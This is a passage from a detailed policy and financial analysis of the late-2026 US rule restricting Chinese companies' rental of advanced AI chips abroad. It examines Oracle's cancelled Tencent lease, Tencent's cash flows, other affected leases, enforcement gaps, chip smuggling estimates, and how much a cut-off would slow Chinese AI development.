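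That answer is weaker for chips already in place. Under the 2009 opinion's reasoning, Oracle is still the user of its machines when Tencent rents them, so BIS has to argue that the chips' use has changed even though their user has not. The argument is reasonable, because the EAR treat end use and end user separately, but it would also let BIS regulate many other services. Judicial review of export controls is limited, so a court may never decide the question.

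The bill would largely settle the matter for future leases if the Senate passed it. Republicans and Democrats both back the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

BIS also skipped the usual public comment before issuing the rule, citing the 2018 statute as its authority to do so. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. The claim of urgency looks weak, since BIS had asked the public about rented chips in October 2023 and the government had been drafting the rule since the summer. But several months' notice would have given Chinese companies and their suppliers time to ship as many chips as they could.

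### The status of earlier leases

Cloud companies have more to lose from BIS's statements about past arrangements. The assertions that Morrison Foerster called contestable concern data centres that Chinese companies were already using remotely. If BIS treated some of those arrangements as violations of the older rules, suppliers could face penalties for deals their lawyers had approved. Civil penalties under the 2018 statute can reach twice the value of the transaction.

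Part of the dispute is over the word "for". BIS wrote that a licence was already required to supply advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in China or another D:5 country. A supplier to Oracle would have said it was shipping chips to Oracle, an American company. But a cloud company that buys 36,000 chips only after ByteDance has agreed to rent them can be said to buy them for ByteDance. On that reading, many of the leases of 2025 and 2026 needed licences that nobody applied for.

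The companies have the stronger case. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 support them, and Wiley Rein says that US export controls before November did not bar data centres from providing remote access to China. BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and it would not have needed to extend them if they had already covered the leases. The only penalty BIS has stated for existing data centres that fail to get a licence is the loss of future supplies, which suggests it was unsure how far it could punish them for what they had already done.

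On 31 May 2026, six months before the rental rule, BIS issued guidance on the delivery of advanced chips. It confirmed that companies with a Chinese parent still needed a licence to receive them anywhere in the world. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, data centres that may have received chips without a licence did not have to stop using them "until further notice". Unless the November rule counts as that notice, a Chinese-owned data centre that may have received chips unlawfully has no deadline, while an operator that bought its chips lawfully and rents them to Tencent has a 90-day deadline.

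### Counting chips across sites

Morrison Foerster advised companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. Large cloud companies routinely connect their sites so that one can take over when another fails. If BIS therefore counts all of a company's sites in Southeast Asia as one, hundreds of small Chinese customers, each renting a few chips, could together push it past the threshold of 758 H100s. The company would then need a licence for ordinary business that has little to do with training advanced models.

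But without such a provision, a cloud company could divide a large cluster among neighbouring buildings, connect them with fast cables and stay under the threshold in each. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which might give them a small, isolated group that they can count. Separating them would be expensive for the large cloud companies, which make money by shifting work to whichever machines are free.

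The rule does not add together chips from unconnected companies. Tencent could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,000, and every operator would be under its limit. Training one large model across scattered sites would be slow, but Tencent could use the chips for experiments or for answering users' requests, which can run separately at each site.

### Finding out who the customer is

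An operator has to know its customer's ultimate parent, but the paperwork may reveal little about it. The Nscale documents, for example, left out ByteDance's name. Nscale itself presumably knew whom it was dealing with, but a reseller's supplier or the maker of the servers may have only a Singapore company's name and an assurance.

The commercial recommender exemption is even harder to check, because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. An operator can see how many chips a tenant uses and how much electricity they draw, but it usually can't see the tenant's code or data, so BIS will depend mostly on what tenants declare.

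The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) raised a similar problem with the H200 licences of January 2026, arguing that intended use inside China is structurally very difficult to verify. Data centres in Malaysia or Norway are easier to check because the operator is not a Chinese company, the local government may cooperate, and American officials can ask to visit. The operator can also switch the machines off if a tenant breaks its promises, but a seller cannot do this to chips in Shenzhen.

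### Whether BIS can enforce it

The Megaspeed case raises doubts about requiring more licences as a remedy. If Megaspeed sent Nvidia servers to China, it broke rules in place since 2022. Commerce had been investigating since 2024. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) asks how much of the diversion problem new licence requirements can solve, compared with better enforcement of the old ones. It also notes that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries, and that it is unclear how the government will measure success.

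The new requirements would have made some difference with Megaspeed. As a Singapore company, it would not have qualified for the American exemption, so its suppliers would have needed a licence for every shipment to Singapore or Malaysia. BIS could have asked who the tenants were and where the servers would be installed before any chips were shipped, rather than years later. Megaspeed's rentals to Chinese companies were generally lawful at the time, but those above the threshold would also have needed approval under the new rule.

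That early look requires a lot of paperwork. BIS has to review applications from every foreign cloud company in the five countries, including the honest ones, as well as those from existing data centres that must have an answer by 17 February. Customers in Malaysia will turn to American cloud companies, which need no licence to import chips there, if BIS works slowly, but working quickly will leave it little time to investigate complicated chains of ownership.

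BIS also needs help from the governments of countries where it has just said the risk of diversion is high. Tang reports that Singapore has investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have been sent on from there. Malaysia is looking into whether companies reexported chips from its territory, and its trade ministry said that the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". Both governments have good reason to act against smuggling, which involves false papers and embarrasses them. They have less reason to police leases, because renting a computer to a Chinese company breaks no Malaysian or Singaporean export rule and brings in investment.

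Some senators want the Commerce Department to track where AI chips are, which would help it find smuggled ones. Tracking would not have flagged Tencent's lease, because the chips would have stayed in Oracle's data centres for all five years. To enforce section 744.24, BIS needs to know who is logged in, so it must rely on the records of the companies that profit from the rentals.

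## The effects on Tencent, Oracle and other Chinese customers

Tencent published its third-quarter results on 18 November 2026, two weeks after the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease and two days after BIS released its rule. The accounts end on 30 September, so neither event affected them. They still help in judging how much the lease mattered to Tencent, because they show how much else it spends on computing power. Tencent's managers also discussed the US restrictions in a call with analysts that evening.

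### Tencent's accounts to the end of September

Tencent's capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan (about $12.2 billion) in the third quarter, up from 31.9 billion in the first and 52.8 billion in the second, according to 韦 (2026), in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流*. Free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan. Tencent's operations brought in only 2.6 billion. It then paid 65.1 billion for capital expenditure, 4.6 billion for media content and 2.0 billion on its lease liabilities:

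2.6 − 65.1 − 4.6 − 2.0 = −69.1 billion yuan

A quarter earlier its operations had brought in 52.7 billion yuan, according to 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, a Chinese technology column. The main reason for the drop is that Tencent counts advance payments for computing power as part of its operating cash flow. Without them, free cash flow would have been plus 16.9 billion yuan. The advance payments therefore came to

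16.9 + 69.1 = 86.0 billion yuan, or about $12.9 billion, in three months.

The Oracle lease was worth about 47 billion yuan over five years, little more than half of that amount. Tencent evidently had far larger contracts for computing power than journalists had found. Some may be with Chinese suppliers, since Tencent said the money was also for running models and for its cloud customers.

Tencent went from net cash of 58.2 billion yuan at the end of June to net debt of 13.7 billion yuan at the end of September, a change it attributed mainly to large purchases of computing power. Its total borrowings had grown from 251.0 billion yuan at the start of the year to 380.1 billion, and in October it issued further notes worth $1.8 billion and 26 billion yuan. Tencent is not in financial trouble, as its stakes in listed companies alone were worth 505.4 billion yuan.

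Tencent's revenue rose 8 per cent to 207.3 billion yuan, but operating profit by its preferred measure fell 6 per cent. 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) noted that profit had grown by at least 10 per cent in every quarter of the past year. Without the new AI products, operating profit would have risen 8 per cent.

### What Tencent's managers said about the rule

The first analyst to speak, Robin Zhu of the research firm Bernstein, asked about the rule. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that Martin Lau, Tencent's president, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and said they set back everyone in China. Lau said Chinese companies had less access to advanced computing power, whether they rented it abroad or built it there. He said training would suffer and the next version of Hunyuan might take longer to release.

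Only the part about renting describes a change. Tencent had needed a US licence since 2023 to receive advanced chips in its own data centres abroad, and BIS would presumably have refused one.

Lau did not say how long the delay would be. By 卫夕指北's count, Tencent had been releasing a major Hunyuan version about every two months since it rebuilt its training systems in February. It released a preview of Hy3 in late April, the full model in July, a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the full Hy4 on 4 November. The two previews came four months apart, so on the same schedule a preview of Hy5 would have come out around the end of December, about when investors had expected it.

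In accounts published just after the call, Lau said only that Tencent's next model might take longer. Some later reports were more definite. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) wrote on 27 November that Tencent had said the model "would be delayed".

Tencent's managers were much less worried about running finished models. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said Chinese chips could already run efficient models such as Hy4 Flash well, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Hy4 Flash costs users 95 per cent less than the full Hy4. Mitchell said Chinese chips were producing far more text per second than Tencent had thought possible a year earlier, and that the company was still adding capacity from domestic suppliers.

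Losing foreign chips is unlikely to hold back Xiaowei, the agent that Tencent is adding to WeChat, although serving 1.4 billion users had looked like a good reason to want 100,000 more chips. Xiaowei runs on a fairly small model, and Lau said that offering it to every WeChat user would cost less per quarter than Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao had cost in a quarter earlier in the year. About 30 million people a day were using Xiaowei by November.

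Mitchell had not yet seen any harm to the cloud business either, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). Cloud revenue grew 35 per cent in the third quarter, up from 21 per cent in the second. Part of the growth came from WorkBuddy, an AI assistant for office work, whose revenue was more than five times that of the previous quarter. Tencent's income from renting out AI chips also rose by more than 30 per cent in three months.

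Tencent's decision to rent more chips to others seems odd when it is short of them for training. In August, its managers said they could make a profit of more than 30 per cent by reselling computing power they had prepaid for a few months earlier, but would not do so. By November, they were offering part of their new capacity to outside customers. 卫夕指北 suggests that investors wanted to see some return on the spending and that more efficient models had left chips free. Tencent may also be renting out chips that are poorly suited to training, like the H20. It did not give a breakdown, so its shortage could be severe for large training runs but mild for everything else.

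### What the cancelled lease may have contributed

Lau was answering a question about the rule, and nobody at Tencent names Oracle in the published accounts of the call. But the timing suggests that the rule was not the only cause of the shortage. 东方财富网's *腾讯高管谈最新收紧限制对AI影响* (2026), published at nine that evening, reports that Tencent's executives described a fall in currently available computing power. The rule took effect only the next day, and data centres already serving Chinese companies could lawfully continue without a licence until 17 February 2027, well after Hy5 was expected.

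Tencent's supply could have fallen sooner for three reasons. Suppliers may have stopped deliveries as soon as they read the rule, Nvidia was already limiting how much its cloud customers could rent to Chinese companies, and Tencent had lost the Oracle chips. Tencent's other known rentals abroad are 15,000 Blackwell chips from Datasection, most of which it had taken, and about 6,000 planned with Nscale. Together they equal about 52,000 H100s. If Oracle's chips were H100s, the cancelled lease made up roughly two-thirds of the foreign capacity Tencent is known to have arranged.

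That share would be smaller if the 86 billion yuan of advance payments bought a lot of capacity elsewhere. The effect on Tencent's next model also depends on whether Oracle had switched the chips on. If Tencent was already training on them, it lost working machines while preparing for Hy5. If Oracle had yet to install them, Tencent lost capacity it had been counting on for 2027, and the effect would be smaller.

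### The prepaid contracts

Tencent came closest to discussing the lease when Mitchell commented on its advance payments. Mitchell said they had been unusually high in the second and third quarters and would now decline because Tencent had signed the long-term contracts it wanted. Tencent was also exiting some prepaid contracts for computing power "because of recent changes", according to 卫夕指北. 韦 (2026) reported in *腾讯：现金资本支出已经处于峰值水平，预计会开始回落* that these cancellations could return advance payments to Tencent in some quarters.

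The Oracle lease fits this description closely. It was a contract for computing power, Tencent was reportedly paying about 30 per cent in advance, and it had ended two weeks before the call. But "recent changes" could equally mean the new rule, and Tencent may have been leaving contracts with other suppliers because it expected those suppliers not to get licences. Mitchell also spoke of Tencent exiting, whereas the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled, though a manager might well use "exiting" for both.

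If Mitchell had Oracle in mind, the remark would be the first indirect confirmation from either company that the contract existed and that Tencent had paid something towards it. It would also suggest that Tencent expected at least part of the money back. It would not show how much Tencent had paid, or whether Oracle had returned any of it by then. *Oracle Just Walked Away From a $7 Billion Tencent AI Deal* (Ehsan, 2026) listed what had happened to the advance as one of the unknowns on 5 November.

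A full refund of a $2.1 billion advance (about 14 billion yuan) would be enough to eliminate Tencent's net debt as of the end of September. Tencent's fourth-quarter accounts will cover the cancellation, but they may combine any refund from Oracle with others.

Despite the restrictions, Tencent does not plan to cut its spending much. Mitchell expects payments for capital expenditure to stay near their current peak through 2027 and then fall. Lau said equipment was expensive in 2026 and would remain so in 2027, but should become much cheaper in 2028. He expects all Chinese AI companies to depend on Chinese chips in the long run.

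### Oracle after the cancellation

Oracle lost little revenue. The lease was worth about 1 per cent of Oracle's $664 billion of remaining performance obligations, its backlog of signed contracts for services it has yet to provide. Ehsan notes that Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI cloud contracts from June to August 2026. At that rate, it would replace the $7 billion in about three weeks. It is unclear whether Oracle ever counted the lease in its backlog.

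Oracle's share price fell 1.92 per cent on 4 November, the day of the Financial Times report, after rising 5.85 per cent the day before. Ehsan found no source that linked the fall to the report. The fall took about $7.3 billion off Oracle's market value. Shareholders had lost only the profit on the $7 billion lease, which would have been a fraction of its price. The shares had roughly halved over the past year, which Stan attributes to worry about the cost of Oracle's expansion.

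Tencent's $2.1 billion advance mattered more to Oracle than the revenue. If Oracle had received the full amount and had to return it, the refund would use up about a tenth of its recent $20 billion funding round, which included bonds and new shares.

Oracle should be able to rent the chips to someone else, provided it has them. Tencent estimated in August that computing power bought a few months earlier had gained more than 30 per cent in value. If the same was true of this lease, a new customer would pay about $2.08 per chip per hour instead of $1.60, and Oracle would collect about $2.1 billion more over five years. Oracle would lose about $117 million in rent for each month that all the chips stood idle, so it would still earn more than it would have from Tencent if it found a new customer within a year and a half.

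The rule improves Oracle's chances because it puts local competitors in Southeast Asia at a disadvantage. Outsiders may never know who took over Tencent's capacity, because the sites and the type of chip are not public.

Oracle's results for its fiscal second quarter, which ended on 30 November, will be its first to cover the cancellation. Even if the lease had been in the backlog, removing it would reduce the total by 1 per cent, which would be hard to spot among new contracts. A refund would be easier to see, since $2.1 billion is a lot of cash for a company that has been spending more than it takes in.

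ByteDance is a much bigger concern for Oracle than Tencent is. Oracle still supplies ByteDance from several data centres in Malaysia, and Ehsan warned on 5 November that this business now carried the same political risk as the Tencent lease. On 16 November, BIS imposed a legal requirement on this business, with a set date.

### Alibaba's warning

Alibaba reported its results on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. It said the rule could affect some of its plans to expand data centres around the world and that it was still assessing the consequences, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba already needed a licence to put advanced American chips in its own buildings abroad, so the plans at risk are probably ones in which another company owns the chips, like the Southeast Asian data centres where Alibaba was reportedly training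 its Qwen models in 2025.

Alibaba was more pessimistic than Tencent about its cloud business. It expects growth to slow over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028, EconoTimes reported. Tencent, which reported a day earlier, had seen no harm so far. These statements don't conflict, because Mitchell was describing the past quarter and Alibaba was forecasting. Alibaba also sells more cloud services outside China, where it has fewer ways to replace rented American chips with Chinese ones. EconoTimes attributes the slowdown to the US restrictions, but it covers the forecast in one sentence and doesn't give Alibaba's own reasons.

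Like Tencent, Alibaba is looking to Chinese chips for future growth, according to Ganglani. Neither company has said that Chinese chips could take over the training work it now does abroad.

### The other leases before 17 February 2027

All the leases in the table below exceed the rule's threshold, so each needs a licence because of its customer. At some sites, new chips also need one because of the country. The multiples assume that the Chinese customer uses all the chips. Those for the B300 and GB300 are minimums because they are based on the slower B200's TPP of 36,000.

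| Customer and cloud company | Site | Chips | Multiple of the threshold | Country licence for new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Oracle | Johor, Malaysia | 250,000 B300, projected maximum | 750 or more | No, American company |
| ByteDance, Aolani | Malaysia | 36,000 B200, planned | 108 | Yes |
| ByteDance, Nscale | Glomfjord, Norway | 2,304 B200 | 7 | No |
| INF Tech, Indosat | Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwell | 7 | Yes |
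| Tencent, Datasection | Near Osaka, Japan | 5,000 B200 | 15 | No |
| Tencent, Datasection | Sydney, Australia | 10,000 B300, delayed | 30 or more | No |
| Tencent, Nscale | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300, planned | 18 or more | Yes |

ByteDance's chips in Norway and INF Tech's in Indonesia appear to have been running when BIS published the rule, so they have until 17 February. The same deadline applies to any part of the Johor cluster that Oracle had finished. Planned capacity is at greater risk because suppliers need a licence before they ship the chips. Aolani was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware when its $2.5 billion plan for ByteDance became public in March. Unless most of the 36,000 chips arrived before 19 November, much of that plan now depends on BIS granting licences.

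Some sellers of Nvidia chips are stricter than BIS and refuse to supply any cloud company with Chinese tenants. The rule allows small rentals without a licence for the customer and larger ones with a licence, but this is of little use to a cloud company if nobody will sell it the chips. Sellers lose little by refusing while chips are scarce, because other buyers are waiting, and they avoid the risk of a penalty for a mistake about a customer's tenants.

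The Chinese customers depend on other companies to apply for licences, because the requirement falls on whoever supplies the chips or runs the data centre. For Tencent to keep its capacity near Osaka, Datasection or another company in the supply chain has to apply, describe its customer to BIS and wait for a decision. Any licence may come with conditions that are expensive to meet.

Some operators may prefer to lose Tencent as a customer. Tencent's contracts with Datasection work out to about $1.20 per hour for the computing power of one H100, less than half the market price in October. If the rule releases Datasection from those contracts, it could rent the same chips to someone else for much more. Whether the rule does so depends on the terms of the contracts, which are not public.

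Other operators have more reason to fight for a licence. Nscale's loan for its site in Norway is tied to the ByteDance contract, so losing that contract could cause trouble with the lenders, even though a new tenant should be easy to find. Nscale also continued to do business with Chinese companies after the rule. Its planned lease to Tencent in Indonesia faces both licence requirements, since Nscale is British. An operator might sign such a deal because it expects BIS to grant a licence, or because the contract lets it withdraw if BIS refuses.

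ByteDance has the most at stake and the best argument for an exemption. It can say that part of its rented capacity runs TikTok's recommendations, which BIS exempted. Those chips should not count towards the threshold if Oracle can separate them from the ones that train language models. But the Johor cluster, at its projected size, would need a licence even if ByteDance used less than 1 per cent of it for anything else.

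### Beijing and the host countries

The rule came at an awkward time for both governments. President Trump landed in Shenzhen, Tencent's home city, on the day Tencent reported its results. He was there to meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, in what 财新网 described as the first meeting between the three countries' leaders. Beijing could raise the rule there in person, and had reason to avoid a public quarrel that week. Its foreign ministry had responded mildly to Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers two weeks earlier.

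Beijing's interests are also mixed. It has spent more than a year pushing companies to buy Chinese chips, and Guangdong officials had reportedly made the same request to Tencent before the rule. The United States has given companies a stronger reason to comply by closing off rentals. Lau predicts that everyone will end up using domestic chips, which is the outcome those officials would want. In the meantime, Chinese developers lose training capacity that domestic chipmakers cannot yet replace, which works against the government's goal of having its AI industry lead.

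Malaysia and Singapore have spoken mainly about smuggling. The Malaysian trade ministry's promise about export controls does not commit Malaysia to act against Chinese tenants. The two governments' investigations of chip shipments may help persuade BIS that their companies deserve licences.

Developers in Johor have a good deal to lose if BIS refuses, because they built much of the capacity there with Chinese companies in mind. McKinsey estimates that Chinese companies account for about 30 per cent of the demand from very large cloud companies in the region. American companies could fill some of the space. Indonesia is in a harder position. The two projects there with published chip counts each pair a Chinese customer with a cloud company that is not American, and either fact means that new chips need BIS's approval.

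## Whether cutting off rented chips slows Chinese AI

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rented more than a third of their computing power abroad in the spring of 2026. Few people on either side of the debate doubt that losing it would slow these companies down for a while. The two sides disagree about how long the delay would last and whether the United States gives up more than it gains by cutting them off.

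### The case for a cut-off

A model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on owned chips. Controls on shipments keep the hardware out of China, but they do not stop Chinese developers from using it remotely. Representative Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, Tang reports. BIS wrote in November that its rule would "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips.

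Tan notes that rented chips are good enough for training leading models and analysing intelligence, but that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions require physical access to chips. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. No one has reported that Tencent planned military work on Oracle's chips.

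Supporters of a cut-off also want a stronger position in trade talks. Washington secured continued supplies of Chinese rare earths partly by suspending some new export controls. Its offer of H200 chips is worth less to Beijing while Chinese companies can rent the more powerful B200 in Malaysia. American AI developers also have a commercial interest in a cut-off, since Chinese rivals could use rented American chips to catch up and undercut their prices.

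According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), many who favour strict controls, including Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, think AI may be months away from recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors. They argue that the United States has little time left to use its lead in computing power, and that it can slow its own developers for safety's sake only if China slows down too.

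### The case for leases

Nvidia argues that selling widely keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. It has said it "forfeited the world's second-largest commercial market to foreign competitors" because of export controls, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang regards self-improving AI as one more step in normal development. He and others who oppose tighter controls expect them to speed up China's move to its own chips.

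SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, made the most detailed case for leases in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026). Patel and colleagues wrote that leases send the profits to American companies and let the United States monitor what Chinese developers are doing and cut off their access "almost instantly". They added that American start-ups rely on models and software that Chinese developers give away. They favour some limits on China, but would rather follow the AI Diffusion Rule's approach than ban remote access.

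Tan writes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. These companies generally say they do not look at what their customers run, but they are technically able to. Tan also reports the argument that Washington can use a cut-off only once and should save it until Chinese AI is more threatening.

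It is hard to justify letting Nvidia sell H200s to China while restricting rentals on these grounds, since American companies give up that control when they sell the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology saw mixed signals as early as January, when the government reopened H200 sales just as Congress was considering limits on remote access.

### Both cases applied to Oracle's lease

Oracle cancelled the lease within five weeks of it becoming public, which shows that Washington can end a lease quickly, as Patel and colleagues said. But officials might have had less success with a small foreign operator that had no American government contracts and depended on Tencent for most of its income.

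A cut-off also comes too late for any model the customer has already trained. If all the chips had been running for three months, Tencent could have trained a model far larger than GPT-4 and copied it to China before Oracle closed the account.

The lease offers less support for the argument about monitoring. No rule required Oracle to tell the government about the lease, and nobody has reported that Oracle or an intelligence agency watched what Tencent was doing. There was no public review either. With a licence application, officials would at least have seen the contract first. But BIS keeps applications confidential, so the public might still have learned nothing.

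Some opponents of a cut-off say that individual renters are too small to matter, but this objection does not apply to Tencent. Tan gives the example of INF Tech, whose chips in Indonesia, about 2,300 of them, are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. Tencent's lease was 43 times as large.

The warning about using a cut-off too early applies more directly, because Chinese companies now know that a contract meant to run until 2031 can end in weeks. Even if Washington allows large leases again, these companies have reason to rely on them less, and a future threat to end the leases would have less effect.

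### Chinese chips

Chinese chips are the main long-term substitute, and in 2026 there were far too few of them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia and that each one is less powerful. Huawei plans to put more computing power into each chip, connect far more chips into one system and improve its software. Somala and Bye expect large gains by 2030, but they think export controls will hold back the most important of these improvements and Huawei is unlikely to catch up by then.

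Connecting more chips can make up for some of their weakness, but it uses more electricity, which China has in abundance. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI servers, about twice what 100,000 H100s would draw. But its computing power is only about 7 per cent that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

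Market share can give a misleading picture of this shortage, because Chinese companies' share would rise if imports fell, even if their production did not grow. Analysts expect these companies to supply 90 per cent of the home market for AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

Martin Lau of Tencent expects Chinese suppliers to catch up eventually, 财新网 reports. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that controls on chips and hardware alone would not stop China from further developing advanced AI.

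A cut-off gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, as Nvidia warns. In the short run this should make little difference, because Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity and memory rather than customers. Even Patel and colleagues claim only that leases make China "even slightly" less motivated to use its own chips. Over several years the extra demand could matter more, since it would give Chinese chipmakers money to invest and experienced customers who could help improve their software.

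### Other clouds, including American ones

Switching to a cloud company outside the United States does not get around the rule if that company uses American chips. The company could use Chinese chips instead, but Tan notes that Chinese suppliers have very few to export.

Data centres inside the United States are a larger gap. Selling a chip to an American data centre is not an export, so BIS has little power over who uses it. After the rule took effect, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) pointed out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred other countries because American agencies can watch them more easily in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap as well.

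In principle, Tencent could ask Oracle for the same number of chips in Texas. Oracle would be unlikely to agree so soon after giving up the first lease. But the law still leaves the matter largely to Oracle's judgement and informal pressure, as it did in Southeast Asia before November.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling differ greatly. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of about 140,000 chips in 2024, which would be about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year. Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips, but some of the allegations may be false and other cases have probably never come to light. Nanos and colleagues, who track chips from production to destination, put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts, which would be about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each.

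| Estimate by | Period | Chips smuggled into China |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | Almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, allegations only |
| ChinaTalk | To spring 2026 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (193,500 to 1,345,000) |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or about 1.1 million H100s |

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' trade records often disagree.

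Even a single company's chips can be hard to count. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Only about 40,000 H200s had entered China under the new licences, though Beijing had approved 400,000.

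Smuggling could replace part of what Chinese companies lose. But a large training run needs its chips in one place, and it would be hard to assemble 100,000 identical chips from many small shipments. Smuggled chips were already very expensive before the rule. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group, which should make large diversions harder.

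### More efficient training

DeepSeek is the usual example of how Chinese developers can do more with fewer chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under the 2022 rules. The paper credits efficient model designs and better software. But DeepSeek still needed American hardware, and BIS stopped unlicensed sales of the H800 in 2023.

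A cluster just under the new rule's threshold could train DeepSeek-V3 in about 130 days. As training methods become more efficient, a developer could train a better model on the same cluster, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective. If Washington wants to keep a particular military capability out of reach, it will have to lower the threshold.

Efficiency does much less to close the gap between China and the United States. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and American developers can apply them to far more chips. A Chinese company would gain on its American rivals only with improvements that they could not copy or had not already found.

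### How far behind Chinese developers are

In May 2025 Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, predicted in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep a more important advantage in total computing power. If Chinese models did catch up, they do not seem to have stayed level. Chan testified to the House select committee on China in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind.

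Chan blamed a shortage of money as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But by December, DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had more money than computing power to spend it on, according to Jing Yang of The Information in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026). This is one journalist's assessment, but it fits Tencent's large advance payments and Lau's warning that the next Hunyuan model might take longer.

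A large gap in computing power may cause only a short delay. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025) predicted that China would be only three to six months behind America with a fifth of the computing power, because each country divides its chips among many companies. Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. If Beijing gave one developer a much larger share of China's chips, that developer could catch up even while China's total computing power fell further behind America's.

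Rhodium Group estimated how American policy would change the gap. It compared the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, rented chips included. In one scenario President Trump allows Chinese companies to rent through large American cloud companies. In the other, the government strictly limits rentals, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures show how many times more computing power the United States would have:

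| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group estimates that the United States would have 12 times as much computing power as China in 2027 with strict enforcement, and 6 times as much without it. Ending rentals alone would raise the ratio to about 9, if they still supplied the same share of China's computing power as in ChinaTalk's spring estimate. By 2030, Chinese chip production would matter about as much as American policy. The United States would have five times as much computing power as China either with open rentals and slow Chinese production or with strict enforcement and fast Chinese production.

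These ratios can be turned into a rough delay. Leading developers have tended to multiply the computing power they use for training by a similar factor each year, so a given ratio corresponds to a certain amount of time, and the time grows with the logarithm of the ratio. If a fivefold gap means three to six months, a twelvefold gap means

(3 to 6 months) × log 12 ÷ log 5 ≈ 5 to 9 months.

A sixfold gap would mean about three to seven months. Strict enforcement would therefore add roughly one to three months in 2027, and ending rentals alone would add less. This calculation assumes the two countries will divide their chips among companies as they did in 2025.

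*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar upper figure for the lag, nine months. But it also cites the immaturity of Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. The rule on rentals would therefore account for only part of such a lag.

A lag of a few months is only a delay if AI keeps advancing at a steady pace. It could become permanent if recursive self-improvement lets the leading developer speed up faster than anyone else can follow. That is why Anthropic and Huang can agree that a cut-off sets China back some months and still disagree about whether it is worthwhile. Rhodium Group regards recursive self-improvement as the fundamental question, and thinks a fully autonomous form is not yet possible but may be near.

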